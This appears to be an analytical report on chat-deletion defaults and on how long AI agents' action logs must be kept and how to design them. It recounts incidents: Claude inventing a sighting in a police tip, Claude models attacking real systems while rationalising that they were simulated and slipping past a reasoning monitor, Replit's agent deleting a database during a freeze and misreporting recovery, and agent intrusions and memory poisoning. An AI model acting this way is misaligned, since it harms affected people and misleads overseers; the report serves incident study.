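| Comfort, emotional questions in first session | 5.96 | 5.20 | Yes (p = .016) |
| Comfort, emotional questions in second session | 6.04 | 5.87 | No |
| Comfort, all questions | 5.93 | 5.65 | No |
| Honesty, all questions | 6.58 | 6.45 | No |
| Words typed, all questions | 83.7 | 71.3 | No |
| Enjoyment, emotional questions in second session | 4.77 | 5.70 | Yes (p = .030) |

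The gap in comfort on emotional questions was less than half a point, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.03 to 0.86, so the true effect could be close to zero. The gap came from people who were asked the emotional questions in their first session. Those who had already chatted about their hobbies were about as comfortable with the companion as with the stranger.

The results for honesty are harder to interpret because both groups rated their own honesty so highly that a promise to forget could hardly have raised it. Cox and colleagues also measured how people felt about disclosing, but did not read the messages to see what they disclosed. The stranger's group typed about 12 more words on average, but that difference could be due to chance.

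The study had no ordinary chatbot for comparison, so the gap may be due to the stranger putting people at ease or the companion putting them off. Several people in the companion group found the emotional questions intrusive when they came first, an understandable reaction to a new chatbot that had just said it would remember everything. ChatGPT doesn't usually open with such questions, so making its chats disappear could help less than the gap in this study suggests.

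### Feeling safe without deletion

In the study by Cox and colleagues, one group's chatbot said it would forget, but the researchers logged every message in both groups to fix technical problems and count words. One participant felt able to be honest because their thoughts "were not collected and saved". Another wrote, "It wouldn't remember anything so I YOLO'd and shared personal info".

The chatbot had promised only that it would not remember, but these participants took that to mean it would not store what they said either. Users of a temporary chat could easily make the same mistake, since the assistant forgets the conversation while the company keeps a copy for weeks. The study therefore shows that a promise to forget made people more comfortable without any deletion, but it cannot show what real deletion would add.

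Companies have a commercial reason to promise that messages will disappear. According to MSI's *Research Recap*, a summary of marketing research, disappearing messages between a company's representative and a customer can increase the customer's trust. But if a misleading promise relaxes people as much as a true one, their comfort is a poor measure of how well a product protects them. Cox and colleagues warn that even giving users more control over their data could make them overconfident that it is safe.

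There is a little evidence about people who control their own records instead of relying on a provider's promise to delete them. *PrivacySIM* (2026) summarises a survey by Zufferey and colleagues in which people who ran an AI model on their own equipment reported sharing most kinds of personal information more often than other chatbot users did. That control may have made them more open, but people who go to the trouble of running their own model probably differ from other users in many ways.

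Many people confide in chatbots that keep records. In DuckDuckGo's *Survey* of 1,944 American adults in June 2026, 32% of AI users said they had told a chatbot something they had kept from people such as a close friend, a parent or a doctor. DuckDuckGo offers its own private AI chat, so it has an interest in this result. But *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) cites analyses of real conversations in which users frequently shared details such as health conditions and passport numbers. A disappearing default would most increase candour among people who currently hold back, and nobody has measured how many there are.

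### What people share when it will disappear

Experiments on messages between people give clearer evidence of changes in behaviour. *Temporary sharing prompts unrestrained disclosures that leave lasting negative impressions* (Hofstetter, Rüppell and John, 2017) reports a field study in which research assistants asked 296 people on a university campus to take a selfie for public display. When told the photo would stay up for only an hour, 70% agreed, compared with 58% otherwise. Among everyone approached, 52% of those in the temporary condition took an uninhibited photo, compared with 15% of those in the other. Most of these photos were tame, with a hand gesture or a silly face.

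In an online version with 428 people, 45% of those promised temporary sharing took an uninhibited selfie, compared with 30% of those told the sharing would be permanent. The temporary group worried less about privacy, which helped explain the difference. But in both studies, people who rated the photos thought the temporary sharers had worse judgement.

The sharers probably did not expect to make a bad impression. When Hofstetter and colleagues asked people to imagine sending a risqué selfie, 54% thought it would make a better impression on Snapchat than in an ordinary message. Only 31% of those who imagined receiving it agreed. In another experiment, telling viewers that a photo had been temporary did not soften their opinion of the person in it. The bad impression also lasted for at least two days after the photo disappeared.

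Freer disclosure can help someone using a chatbot. A man who admits how much he drinks will get better advice about his medication than one who reports half as much. The same admission could hurt him if the company still had a copy and his wife's lawyer obtained it during a divorce. Judging by the selfie experiments, a reader might make little allowance for the fact that the chat was supposed to disappear. In that case, he would have been safer with a chatbot that made him a little more cautious.

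Making photos disappear can increase sharing without making it more reckless. He, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing User Privacy Through Ephemeral Sharing Design*, ran an experiment with 70,275 users of a dating app, who could attach a photo when they asked to match with someone. The photo disappeared after the recipient saw it for one randomly chosen group and stayed for the other. The group with disappearing photos sent 52% more photos and made 3.3% more matches, and these effects did not fade over the 18-day experiment. Explicit photos made up just under 4% of the total in both groups.

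This result may not carry over to AI. In a follow-up experiment with 105 people, He and colleagues found that disappearing photos reduced worries about what other users might do with a picture, but not worries about the platform. With so few participants, they could have missed a small effect on worries about the platform. Still, an AI chat has no other user to receive it, and many people worry about the company.

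### How many people choose a private mode

In July 2013 Snap published an essay that asked what social media would look like if "ephemerality was the default and permanence, at most, an option". No major AI assistant works that way, so researchers cannot observe in a major product how many users would turn such a default off.

There is also no public figure for how many people switch on a private mode. OpenAI publishes statistics on what people use ChatGPT for, broken down by age and by whether their names are typically masculine or feminine, so it could presumably count temporary chats too. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), an interview study of people who use chatbots for their mental health, found that some turned to temporary chats or to services that did not require an account.

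Even people who tell chatbots very sensitive things often do nothing to protect their privacy. *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025) describes interviews with 21 people who discussed their mental health with chatbots. Ten deliberately protected themselves, mostly by being careful about what they said, while five of the others thought trying to protect themselves was pointless. Only four people mentioned a platform's privacy controls or precautions with their device's sensors.

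The closest available figure on how often people change a default is about model training. Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues (2025), in *Hoovered up as a data point*, surveyed 211 people in the UK who used a chatbot at least monthly, and only 7% had opted out of letting companies train models on their chats. That fits the argument that people stick with defaults, but it doesn't show why. Some may be happy to contribute their chats, and others may not know they can refuse. Many participants also wrongly believed that a trained model could later unlearn their information.

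An awkward design can also reduce how many people opt out. *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023) reports that only five of the ChatGPT users interviewed knew about its privacy controls. At that time, the easier way to opt out of training also switched off chat history. Users who wanted to keep their history had to fill in a separate form, linked from a help article. One interviewee said they probably wouldn't bother with the form.

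People may choose differently when a privacy option is put in front of them. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) gave ten computer science students a simulated ChatGPT with a panel that appeared when they tried to send personal details. The panel included the option to opt out of training, and seeing it made the students more aware of the opt-out and led them to use it more. The sample is tiny, and the researchers supplied the personal details, so the students weren't risking their own. But if many people choose privacy once they notice the option, a well-timed prompt could achieve some of what a disappearing default would, without deleting the chats of people who want to keep them.

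Survey answers about privacy settings are weaker evidence, because what people say they would do may differ a good deal from what they have done. *From Awareness to Practice* (Gumusel, Yan and Otenen, 2026) asked 267 American chatbot users how likely they would be to review or adjust their privacy settings after a chat. Some were keen and others indifferent, with frequent users keener than the rest.

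None of these studies randomly assigned people to different retention defaults, so none can show how much the default matters compared with having the option to make chats disappear. Google's staff chats, which deleted themselves unless employees turned history on, are a poor substitute for such an experiment, because employees of a company that expects lawsuits have their own reasons to let messages be deleted.

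### What people lose without a history

Among people in Cox and colleagues' study who began with the questions about hobbies, those with the companion enjoyed the later emotional conversation more, by almost a full point, and were keener to continue after both sessions. Some participants said they felt closer to the chatbot because it continued from their earlier conversation, so a product that keeps no memory of its users could be less pleasant for the people who return to it most.

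People who use an app with disappearing messages also miss things they didn't save. In interviews with 15 Snapchat users for *Snapchat, Ephemerality, and Loss* (2017), people described losing photos, videos and the context they needed to understand a later message. To avoid this, they saved things in advance or helped each other keep them. A chatbot user has no friend in the conversation who could keep a copy, and may not realise an answer was worth saving until it is gone.

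The loss is probably smallest for someone who only wants to vent. Several people compared talking to the stranger to keeping a diary, and Cox and colleagues cite research in which writing about feelings helped people whether or not they reread it. A tax calculation or a record of symptoms is different, because people may need to read it again. No public figures show how often users reopen old chats, or how much worse an assistant's answers become without chat history.

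### A field experiment on the default

An AI company could answer much of this with an experiment like He and colleagues'. It would recruit tens of thousands of new adult users, who have no archive yet, and randomly give each one of three versions of its assistant. The first would keep chats unless the user opened a temporary one. The second would delete every chat after 30 days unless the user saved it. The third would make users choose between these two arrangements when they signed up, with neither preselected.

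The company would have to delete its own copies on schedule, so that the promise was true this time. To measure the effect of the promise separately, it would remind half of each group in every chat how long the chat would be kept, and tell the other half only when they signed up.

Researchers would count how many people changed the setting, saved a chat or searched for one that had been deleted. To find out whether people spoke more freely, they could use software to label each chat with a broad topic, such as illness or debt, and keep only the totals for each group. Users would have to agree to this, which might make some of them more guarded.

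The experiment should last at least six months, because people notice a missing chat only when they need it. At the end, researchers would ask users what they thought the company had kept, and whether they regretted losing a chat or leaving one on the company's servers. Leaks and subpoenas are too rare for an experiment of this size to measure, so a company would have to weigh those risks separately.

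Suppose that only 5% of chats disappeared in the first group and 80% in the second. Most people would then be keeping whichever setting they were given, and the third group's choices would show what people prefer when they have to choose. If most of that group chose disappearing chats, and few people in the second group regretted losing one, that would be a strong case for deleting chats by default. If most chose to keep their chats, a prominent private mode would suit them better.

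## How long an agent's log must last to be useful in an investigation

Ezell and colleagues want companies to keep complete agent logs for an initial period. The length of that period should depend mainly on the discovery delay, the time between an agent's action and someone learning that it needs investigating. If the delay is longer than the period, the log will be gone before anyone asks for it. In four incidents from 2025 and 2026, the delay ranged from a few days at most to about seven months.

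### The false tip to Philadelphia police

On the night of 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a police website that collects tips about open homicide cases. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model made up tasks for randomly selected web pages and carried them out. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area". The website did not describe the killer, and Claude had not seen anyone.

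Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reported that Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, which was 72 days after Claude sent it. The company told the police on 7 October. The title of The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's False Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026) gives the delay as "81 Days or Nine", counting from the tip or from its discovery. The 72 days matter most for retention, because a 60-day window would have erased the run before anyone knew to look for it. A 90-day window would have kept the run for another 18 days after Anthropic found the tip.

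Anthropic's records included Claude's instructions as well as the text of the tip. According to Bot Mutiny, the company had banned Claude from logging in, opening accounts, buying anything, giving out personal data or submitting anything destructive, but not from submitting forms. Anthropic can fix that gap by rewriting the instructions. Claude also invented a sighting, which is a separate fault. A copy of the completed form would have revealed the invented sighting but not the gap in the instructions.

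The police also had a record. After Anthropic alerted them, they found the submission among the website's tips and confirmed that it had been marked as spam and never forwarded, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026). Anthropic's log could show what Claude sent but not what happened to it afterwards, so the full account depended on two organisations keeping their records, one for at least 72 days and the other for at least 81.

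The number of similar cases is still unclear. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers only those the company had identified by October, which Anthropic says had minimal real-world impact. The paper does not name the organisations involved, partly at their request, so outsiders cannot easily check the other cases against a second set of records.

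### The January incident that Anthropic found in August

Anthropic had already needed much older logs that summer. In July it searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which Claude had attacked real computers instead of simulated ones, and found three incidents. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the tests connected to the internet. Fortune (2026) reported that none of the affected organisations had noticed the intrusions before being told, so the intrusions were discovered only because Anthropic had kept the transcripts.

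The search also missed some transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while gathering records for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models and had agreed to investigate. They contained a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into other organisations' systems in January. Anthropic gives only the months, but the gap was at least 182 days, from 31 January to 1 August, so a 180-day retention window would have been too short.

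Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Anthropic could run it only because it had kept millions of transcripts that nobody had thought suspicious.

Keeping only the runs that monitoring software flags would save space, but it would discard the runs the software missed, which are likely to include the incidents that take longest to discover. Anthropic tested one of its own monitors, which scans a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. It would have missed the most worrying of the incidents, involving Claude Mythos 5, because the model had written that it was in a simulation and the monitor treated that claim as true.

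The transcripts were useful again after Anthropic published its first explanation. On 30 July the company reported, based on what the models wrote in their reasoning, that Claude had apparently attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated. For a longer assessment published on 9 September, researchers restarted the models from points in the saved transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real did little to change Mythos 5's behaviour unless that evidence was unambiguous. Clues that nobody had authorised the attack made Claude Opus 4.7 much less likely to proceed.

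Anthropic concluded that its first explanation had been too generous and that the models had tended to interpret evidence in ways that justified continuing. It could not have run these experiments if it had deleted the transcripts after the July report. The company still found no single root cause in the models' training, and it had not yet studied the January incident in the same depth.

### How Hugging Face reconstructed 17,600 actions

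Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, discovered an intrusion by AI agents much faster. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the first warning came from software that looks for unusual activity in security records and uses a language model to separate real signals from noise. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the agents entered the company's production systems on 11 July 2026 and lost access on 13 July. The company therefore discovered the intrusion within about two and a half days of the agents' entry.

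The company ran its own AI agents over the attacker's action log, which contained more than 17,000 events. The agents reconstructed the attack's timeline, identified the compromised credentials and assessed the real damage in hours instead of days, according to Security Affairs' *AI Agents Turned Into Attackers*.

Hugging Face later published a fuller timeline of about 17,600 actions. It grouped them into roughly 6,280 clusters, which left investigators with far fewer separate steps to interpret. According to the passage quoted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the company reconstructed the actions from the agent's logs on a code sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs.

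The first recovered action dates from 9 July, two days before the agents reached Hugging Face's production systems. The company later corrected its account to say that the recovered campaign lasted about four and a half days, including about two and a half inside its infrastructure. Dubach points out that the duration determines which logs investigators need. If they had started from the agents' entry into production on 11 July, they would have missed the preparations.

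eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* reported that, even with so many recorded actions, Hugging Face could not at first say which language model had driven the agents. In its later timeline, Hugging Face attributes the intrusion to a combination of OpenAI models. The total number of actions is also uncertain, because the timeline covers only those the company could recover.

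### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, spent 12 days building a product with Replit's coding agent. The agent deleted his live database during a freeze that was supposed to prevent changes. Lemkin was using the agent himself and was posting about the deletion by 18 July, so he probably discovered it very quickly.

Lemkin's most useful record was a stored version of the database. The agent told him it had destroyed every version and restoring one was impossible. But in a post dated 18 July, which LatestLY reproduced, he wrote that the rollback had worked. According to Fortune (2025), he suspected that the agent had made up its answer or had not known which recovery options were available.

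When Lemkin also asked the agent why it had deleted the data, it replied that it had "panicked instead of thinking", Tom's Hardware reported. Since the agent had just been wrong about the backups, its explanation was weak evidence. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised a postmortem "to determine exactly what happened", in a post quoted by NDTV. Investigators could not determine that from the restored database. They would need the agent's commands and the instructions it had received. Keeping a log of these for a week or two would have been enough to start the investigation, provided the log was stored where the agent could not delete it.

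### Four delays and four retention windows

The table shows whether a log created at the time of each incident would still have existed when someone discovered the problem.

| Incident | Discovery delay | 30-day window | 90-day window | 180-day window | One-year window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit's deleted database | Probably days at most | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Intrusion at Hugging Face | About 2.5 days at most, from entry | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
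| False tip to Philadelphia police | 72 days | Deleted | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Anthropic's January incident | At least 182 days | Deleted | Deleted | Deleted | Kept |

Four incidents cannot show how common each delay is. They became public because someone noticed them and still had enough evidence to describe them. Both long delays also come from Anthropic's own tests, in which no customer was waiting for a result. Someone whose agent books the wrong flight will usually find out by the day of travel, but may never notice that the agent also sent a private document to a stranger.

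### The arithmetic of a retention window

A simple model shows how the retention window affects the number of cases lost. It assumes that an agent creates 20 records a day and that discovery delays follow an exponential distribution with an average of 45 days, so a hidden incident has the same chance of coming to light each day, however old it is. These numbers are illustrative, not measured.

If *W* is the retention window and *m* is the average delay before an incident is discovered, the share of incidents discovered after their records are deleted is *e*^(−*W*/*m*). With an average delay of 45 days, a 30-day window would hold 600 records and miss about 51% of incidents (*e*^(−30/45)). A 180-day window would hold 3,600 records and miss about 2% (*e*^(−180/45)).

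A retention window of two-thirds of the average delay loses more than half of cases, and a window equal to the average still loses 37%. The delays follow an exponential distribution, in which a few very long delays raise the average but most are shorter than it. Here, half of incidents come to light within 31 days.

The result depends heavily on the average, which nobody knows.

| Assumed average delay | Lost with 30 days | Lost with 90 days | Lost with 180 days | Lost with one year |
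|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 days | 14% | Under 1% | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% |
| 45 days | 51% | 14% | 2% | Under 0.1% |
| 90 days | 72% | 37% | 14% | 2% |
| 180 days | 85% | 61% | 37% | 13% |
| Records held at 20 a day | 600 | 1,800 | 3,600 | 7,300 |

If the average delay is 15 days, there is little reason to keep logs for more than three months. If it is 180 days, a company that keeps logs for a full year still loses about one case in eight. To lose no more than 5% of cases, a company must keep logs for about three times the average delay, which is 135 days when the average is 45.

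Each additional month of logs also covers fewer new incidents than the previous one. With a 45-day average, the first 30 days cover 49% of incidents and the next 30 cover another 25%, but extending the window from 150 to 180 days covers less than 2% more. Each 30-day extension adds 600 records.

The average delay alone is not enough to choose a window. Suppose that 80% of incidents are ordinary mistakes with an average delay of 10 days, and 20% are hidden problems with an average of 185 days. The overall average is still 45 days, but a 30-day window would now lose about 21% of cases instead of the 51% predicted by the simple model, and a 180-day window would lose about 8% instead of 2%. Nearly all the cases lost after 180 days would be hidden problems, which may well be the most serious.

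Discovering an incident does not by itself preserve the log. If Anthropic had deleted logs after 75 days and had not paused deletion, the record of the false tip would have expired on 1 October, three days after the company found it and six days before it told the police. Companies therefore need to suspend deletion as soon as they discover an incident, or keep logs long enough to cover both discovery and the investigation.

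A busy agent may produce far more than twenty records a day. The recovered actions in the Hugging Face case averaged about 3,900 a day, and at that rate a 180-day log would hold about 700,000. Hugging Face's experience suggests that AI can make a log of many thousands of actions readable, and Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts shows that a large developer can store and scan far more.

Privacy is the greater difficulty. Suppose 1,000 people use an agent and one incident a year needs investigating. Under the original assumptions, extending the window from 30 to 180 days would preserve the log for about one additional investigation every two years. The company would also hold 3 million more records of what those people did, any of which could leak or end up in court. That might be worthwhile for an agent that controls bank accounts, but harder to justify for one that only looks up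 recipes.

### Compromises planted months in advance

The model treats each incident as a single action, but some attacks on agents happen in stages. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, September 2026) draws on 23 experts from universities and industry to work out what companies should report when someone attacks an AI agent. It warns that six months, the EU AI Act's minimum retention period for some logs, may pass before anyone recognises a compromise that an attacker has planted gradually.

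An agent's memory can allow an attack to cause harm months later. In one hypothetical case, an accounting agent reads suppliers' emails, and in January an attacker's message leads it to save a false contact for one supplier. In April a message from that contact gives a new bank account, and in August the agent pays an invoice into it. The real supplier complains on 1 September.

A 180-day log is too short for this investigation, even though someone discovered the wrong payment within weeks. The log reaches back only to early March, so investigators could see the payment and the change of bank account, but not why the agent trusted the person who sent the new details. They might correct the account number and leave the false contact in the agent's memory. In such a case, the log must reach back to the oldest record investigators need, which can be much older than the harm.

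Pustozerova and colleagues therefore want companies to record everything an agent reads from or writes to its memory, along with who delegated each task and what agents told one another. Ezell and colleagues give these records less attention because their framework focuses on incidents without an attacker. Some of the material that misleads an agent may exist only briefly while the agent is working, so the software has to save it at the time.

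Keeping a log longer doesn't help if an attacker can change it. A compromised agent might alter records to hide what it did, so Pustozerova and colleagues recommend storing its context in a tamper-proof form. To save space, they suggest that when a document or database has version numbers, the log record the version the agent used instead of a full copy. Memory that the agent can rewrite needs to be saved in full.

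The warning about six months is an expert judgement about how such attacks could work, and the paper does not measure how long they take to discover. Its contributors acknowledge that few attacks on AI systems in operation have been documented, partly because criminals still find phishing and stolen passwords cheaper and more reliable. They also do not settle how much activity before and after an incident a log should cover. Anthropic's January incident gives the warning some support because it took more than six months to find, but it was an accident in a test rather than a planted compromise.

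All this is a good reason to keep the history of changes to an agent's memory for longer than six months, since that history is relatively small and is the record most likely to show why an agent began to trust the wrong person. It is a much weaker reason to keep every screenshot for years.

### The data that would settle the window

To choose a retention period with more confidence, companies would need to record, for each incident, when the earliest relevant action took place, when the harm occurred, when someone discovered it and when investigators last needed the log. They would also need to record which records were useful and whether any had already expired. The gap between the earliest relevant action and the discovery shows how far back the log had to reach, and the date investigators last needed the log shows how long the company had to suspend deletion.

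Incidents would have to be grouped by type, because a mistaken purchase and a poisoned memory are unlikely to have similar delays. With 400 incidents of one type, an estimate that 5% of cases fall outside a given window would have a margin of error of about two percentage points. That is precise enough to choose between 90 and 180 days in most of the examples above.

Simply collecting reported incidents would make the delays before people complain look too short. A database that opened six months ago and covered only incidents since then could not contain a delay of a year. Companies that delete logs after 30 days would also find few older incidents, because they would have no logs left to search, and might wrongly conclude that 30 days was enough. Researchers should therefore follow incidents from the same month for at least two years and count the cases in which someone complained after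 the log was deleted.

Some incidents would still go unnoticed. To estimate how many, a company could ask a random sample of users to let it keep their agents' logs for two years, sealed except for this research. It could then search them every few months with the best software available, as Anthropic did when it re-examined its transcripts. Incidents found only in the later searches would show how many the company would have missed if it had kept the logs for less time.

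Companies may be reluctant to publish how long they take to detect and report incidents. Philadelphia police called Anthropic's delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable", and a company that never searched its old logs would have avoided that criticism. Pustozerova and colleagues point to European aviation, where some safety reports are mandatory and others voluntary. The rules there require identifying details to be removed and protect people who report from punishment. A similar scheme for agents could publish the delays without naming the companies.

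The necessary retention period would probably differ between products. If 95% of mistaken bookings and purchases were discovered within 60 days, keeping a personal assistant's logs for 90 days would be generous. If one in ten memory compromises took more than a year to discover, companies would have to keep the history of memory changes for well over a year, even if they deleted the rest of the log much sooner.

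## Whether a chat can be erased while the agent's log is kept

A personal assistant that keeps its action logs for 90 days could delete its chats after one day, as long as the logs did not contain the chats. This would be a compromise between people who want conversations to disappear and people who want to be able to investigate agents. But keeping the chats out of the logs is difficult, because a user's words are often the reason for an agent's action, and the agent repeats some of them in the emails it writes and the forms it fills in.

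### A hospital stay in an action log

Suppose that on 20 May a tenant tells an agent that she is having surgery and won't be paid until 12 June. She asks it to email her landlord and move her £900 rent payment from 1 June to 15 June. The agent emails the landlord to propose 15 June and, without being asked, mentions the surgery. It then moves the payment to 15 July by mistake. On 20 June the landlord complains that the rent has not arrived and adds a late fee. An investigator would want to know what the agent did, who authorised it and why it went wrong.

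*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes how the conversation and the actions become mixed in the open-source agents it covers. The software begins each task with a list of messages that includes the user's request and background material such as chat history, preferences and stored memories. It sends the list to the model, carries out the tool call the model returns, adds the result to the list and repeats until the task is finished. Private details can therefore turn up in intermediate steps that the user never sees.

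The tenant's surgery could appear in her own message, the model's reasoning, the email and a note attached to the payment. Deleting her message would leave the other three, and no log design can erase the landlord's copy of the email.

Software can't reliably pick out the sentences that caused the action either. The model receives the whole list at every step, so anything in it may affect what the agent does next.

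A product could reduce the problem by starting a new list when it moves from talking to acting. It would show the tenant a short instruction, such as "Move the £900 rent payment from 1 June to 15 June and tell the landlord", and pass on only that text once she approved it. The log would need to include the approved instruction but not the conversation. The agent would not know about the surgery, so it could not mention it to the landlord. This works less well when the task depends on the private details, for example if she wants to ask for more time on medical grounds.

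### Three logs of the same task

A full log holds every message, tool call and result in readable form. A metadata-only log holds facts about each step, such as the time, the tool, the outcome and who approved it, but not the text. An encrypted log holds both the metadata and the text, but the text can be read only with a key, which the keyholder destroys on a set date, in this example 18 August, 90 days after the task.

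| Log | What the agent did | Who authorised it | Why it went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Yes, including the email and the payment dates | Yes, including the wording the tenant approved | Often |
| Metadata only | Partly: it sent an email and changed a payment | Yes, if the log records approvals, but not what the tenant saw | Rarely |
| Encrypted, until 18 August | As in the full log, for someone with the key | As in the full log | Often |
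| Encrypted, after 18 August | As in the metadata-only log | As in the metadata-only log | Rarely |

With the full log, the investigator could see that the tenant asked for 15 June and that the agent entered 15 July on the bank's form. A screenshot might also show that the bank's calendar opened on July and that the agent picked only the day. But the tenant's account of the surgery would stay readable for as long as the log lasted.

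If the log kept only bare metadata, the investigator would learn that the agent changed a payment and that the tenant approved the change, which makes the mistake look like hers. What else the investigator can learn depends largely on what the designers count as metadata. If the entry includes the amount, the old date and the new date, it reveals the July payment without mentioning the surgery. If it also includes the date shown on the confirmation screen, the investigator can tell whether she approved June or July.

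A few fields like these describe a payment almost completely. An email is harder to describe without its text, because writing that text is what the agent did. Metadata can show that the agent wrote to the landlord but not that it disclosed the surgery, and a field recording the disclosure would itself be health information. The compromise therefore works much better for payments and bookings than for messages.

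*AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails*, published by Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends removing personal information before it reaches the log. If a filter replaced the tenant's words with a label such as "health information", an investigator would learn that the email had disclosed something medical, but not what. The filter would have to recognise the passage as health information, though. AWS also recommends logging the rationale for each decision, and the surgery is likely to appear there too.

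Removing the tenant's name would not make the metadata anonymous. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, July 2026), a paper on how organisations monitor and report AI failures, warns that attackers can still recover sensitive information from pseudonymised logs. The landlord could recognise "user 4817" from the rent amount and the two dates. The paper still recommends pseudonyms where feasible, along with access controls and regular checks for ways to re-identify people. It acknowledges that collecting less data protects users but can leave a log without enough detail to trace an incident.

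For most agents the encrypted log looks like the best of the three designs. It gives an investigator the full text for 90 days, and a leak or a court order after that exposes only the metadata. Destroying the key is also easier than deleting the text, because backups may hold encrypted copies for months, and without the key they all become unreadable at once. But the keyholder has to find every copy of the key, and can do nothing about text that someone decrypted and saved before 18 August.

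### A log that still verifies after erasure

In a dispute over a late fee, both sides need to know that nobody has edited the log. A tamper-evident log links its entries with hashes, which are short fingerprints like those that Meta uses to identify the software on its sealed machines. A log that allows erasure would compute two hashes for entry number *n*:

*c*ₙ = H(*r*ₙ ‖ *x*ₙ)

*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁ ‖ *m*ₙ ‖ *c*ₙ)

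H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and ‖ means joining the parts in a fixed format. The private content is *x*ₙ, the metadata is *m*ₙ, and *r*ₙ is a secret random number created for that entry. The result *c*ₙ is called a commitment because it ties the log to one exact text without revealing it. The entry's hash, *h*ₙ, covers the previous entry's hash, the metadata and the commitment.

Suppose entry 5 records the change to the rent payment. Its metadata includes the new date, 15 July, and its content includes a note about the surgery. To erase the note, the company deletes *x*₅ and *r*₅ and keeps everything else. An auditor can still compute H(*h*₄ ‖ *m*₅ ‖ *c*₅) and check that it equals *h*₅, because the erasure did not change any of those values.

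If someone changed July to June in the metadata, the recomputed hash would no longer equal *h*₅. Replacing *h*₅ would cause a mismatch at entry 6, and each further replacement would cause one at the next entry, until the end of the log.

The random number prevents people from working out the erased content by guessing. Although a hash can't be reversed, anyone can hash a guess and see whether it matches. If the log held a plain hash of "Move the rent payment to 15 July", someone who knew the format could try every date in the year in well under a second. They could try a list of hospital departments just as quickly.

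With a secret random number of 256 bits, an attacker would have to try each guess at the content with about 10⁷⁷ possible numbers, which is impossible in practice. The software must create a new number for every entry and delete it with the content, because anyone who later found the number could resume guessing. In an encrypted log, the software can encrypt the number with the content, so destroying the key makes both unreadable.

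Erasure also means that, after 18 August, the landlord could not prove that his copy of the email matches the log, because he would not have the random number. The tenant still could if she had saved the number and the exact text.

The company running the log could still rewrite all of it and recompute every hash in the chain, so someone else has to hold a recent hash for comparison. A valid chain also doesn't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it.

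### An individual proposal at the IETF

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a standard format for agents' logs that uses a similar chain. It is a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, but the IETF has not endorsed it. The status page for the first version, from March, lists Sharif as the only author and shows no publication stream. The current version dates from August and expires in February 2027.

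The draft separates text from actions quite strictly. The log contains hashes of prompts, outputs and tool parameters instead of the originals, and a developer who needs the originals for debugging has to store them in a separate system. The log records are small. Sharif estimates that an agent producing 10,000 records a day would generate 3.6 to 7.2 gigabytes a year before compression.

However, the draft uses plain SHA-256 hashes of the content and recommends keeping them after the company erases the text. Sharif argues that nobody can reverse the hash of an erased text, but someone could still guess a short, predictable text and check the guess against the hash. Records can include a random value, but it is used only to detect records that an attacker has copied and resubmitted, not to hash the content.

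Erasure also weakens the chain in Sharif's design, where each record contains a hash of the whole record before it. When a company erases a record, it leaves a "tombstone" with the original time and hash, and auditors accept that the chain breaks at that point. They can no longer recompute the original hash, so they cannot check whether the tombstone's time is genuine. The draft also sets the tombstone's outcome to "success", whatever the original outcome. If the bank had refused to move the tenant's rent, erasing the record would remove the refusal. Hashing the metadata with a commitment avoids both problems, because the metadata stays in place.

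The draft is stronger on authorisation. Its August version, unlike the March one, requires software to record a refusal before the refused action would have run. For systems that EU law classes as high-risk, it also requires a record before an agent sends a message, changes outside data or moves money, and a second record of the result afterwards.

In the draft's example of a £500 transfer, the advance record includes a confidence score of 0.97 and a reference to a payment policy, but it does not identify anyone who approved the payment. The tenant's log would have to record whether she, a standing rule or the agent itself had approved the new date.

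### Who writes the log and who holds the keys

Because an agent could alter its own log, Sharif would let agents write their own records only at the two lowest of five trust levels. At the other three levels, a separate gateway or monitor should write the records and sign them with its own key. In the tenant's case, a gateway between the agent and the bank would record the date given in the agent's request, whatever the agent later told her.

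Sharif also suggests keeping a second copy of the log that accepts new entries but no changes. Someone other than the agent's operator would run it, and regular comparisons between the two copies would reveal missing or altered entries. AWS offers storage that prevents such changes. Text in this kind of storage normally couldn't be erased, but a company could encrypt the text before storing it, keep the key elsewhere and destroy the key on the set date.

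Who holds the key matters as much as the date. If only the tenant held it, the provider's staff could not read about her surgery. But she might lose the key, or refuse to use it when the log would help the landlord. A provider is easier to reach and less likely to lose a key, but it may be investigating its own mistake. It also decides whom to help, as OpenAI did when it refused to give British Columbia the Tumbler Ridge chats.

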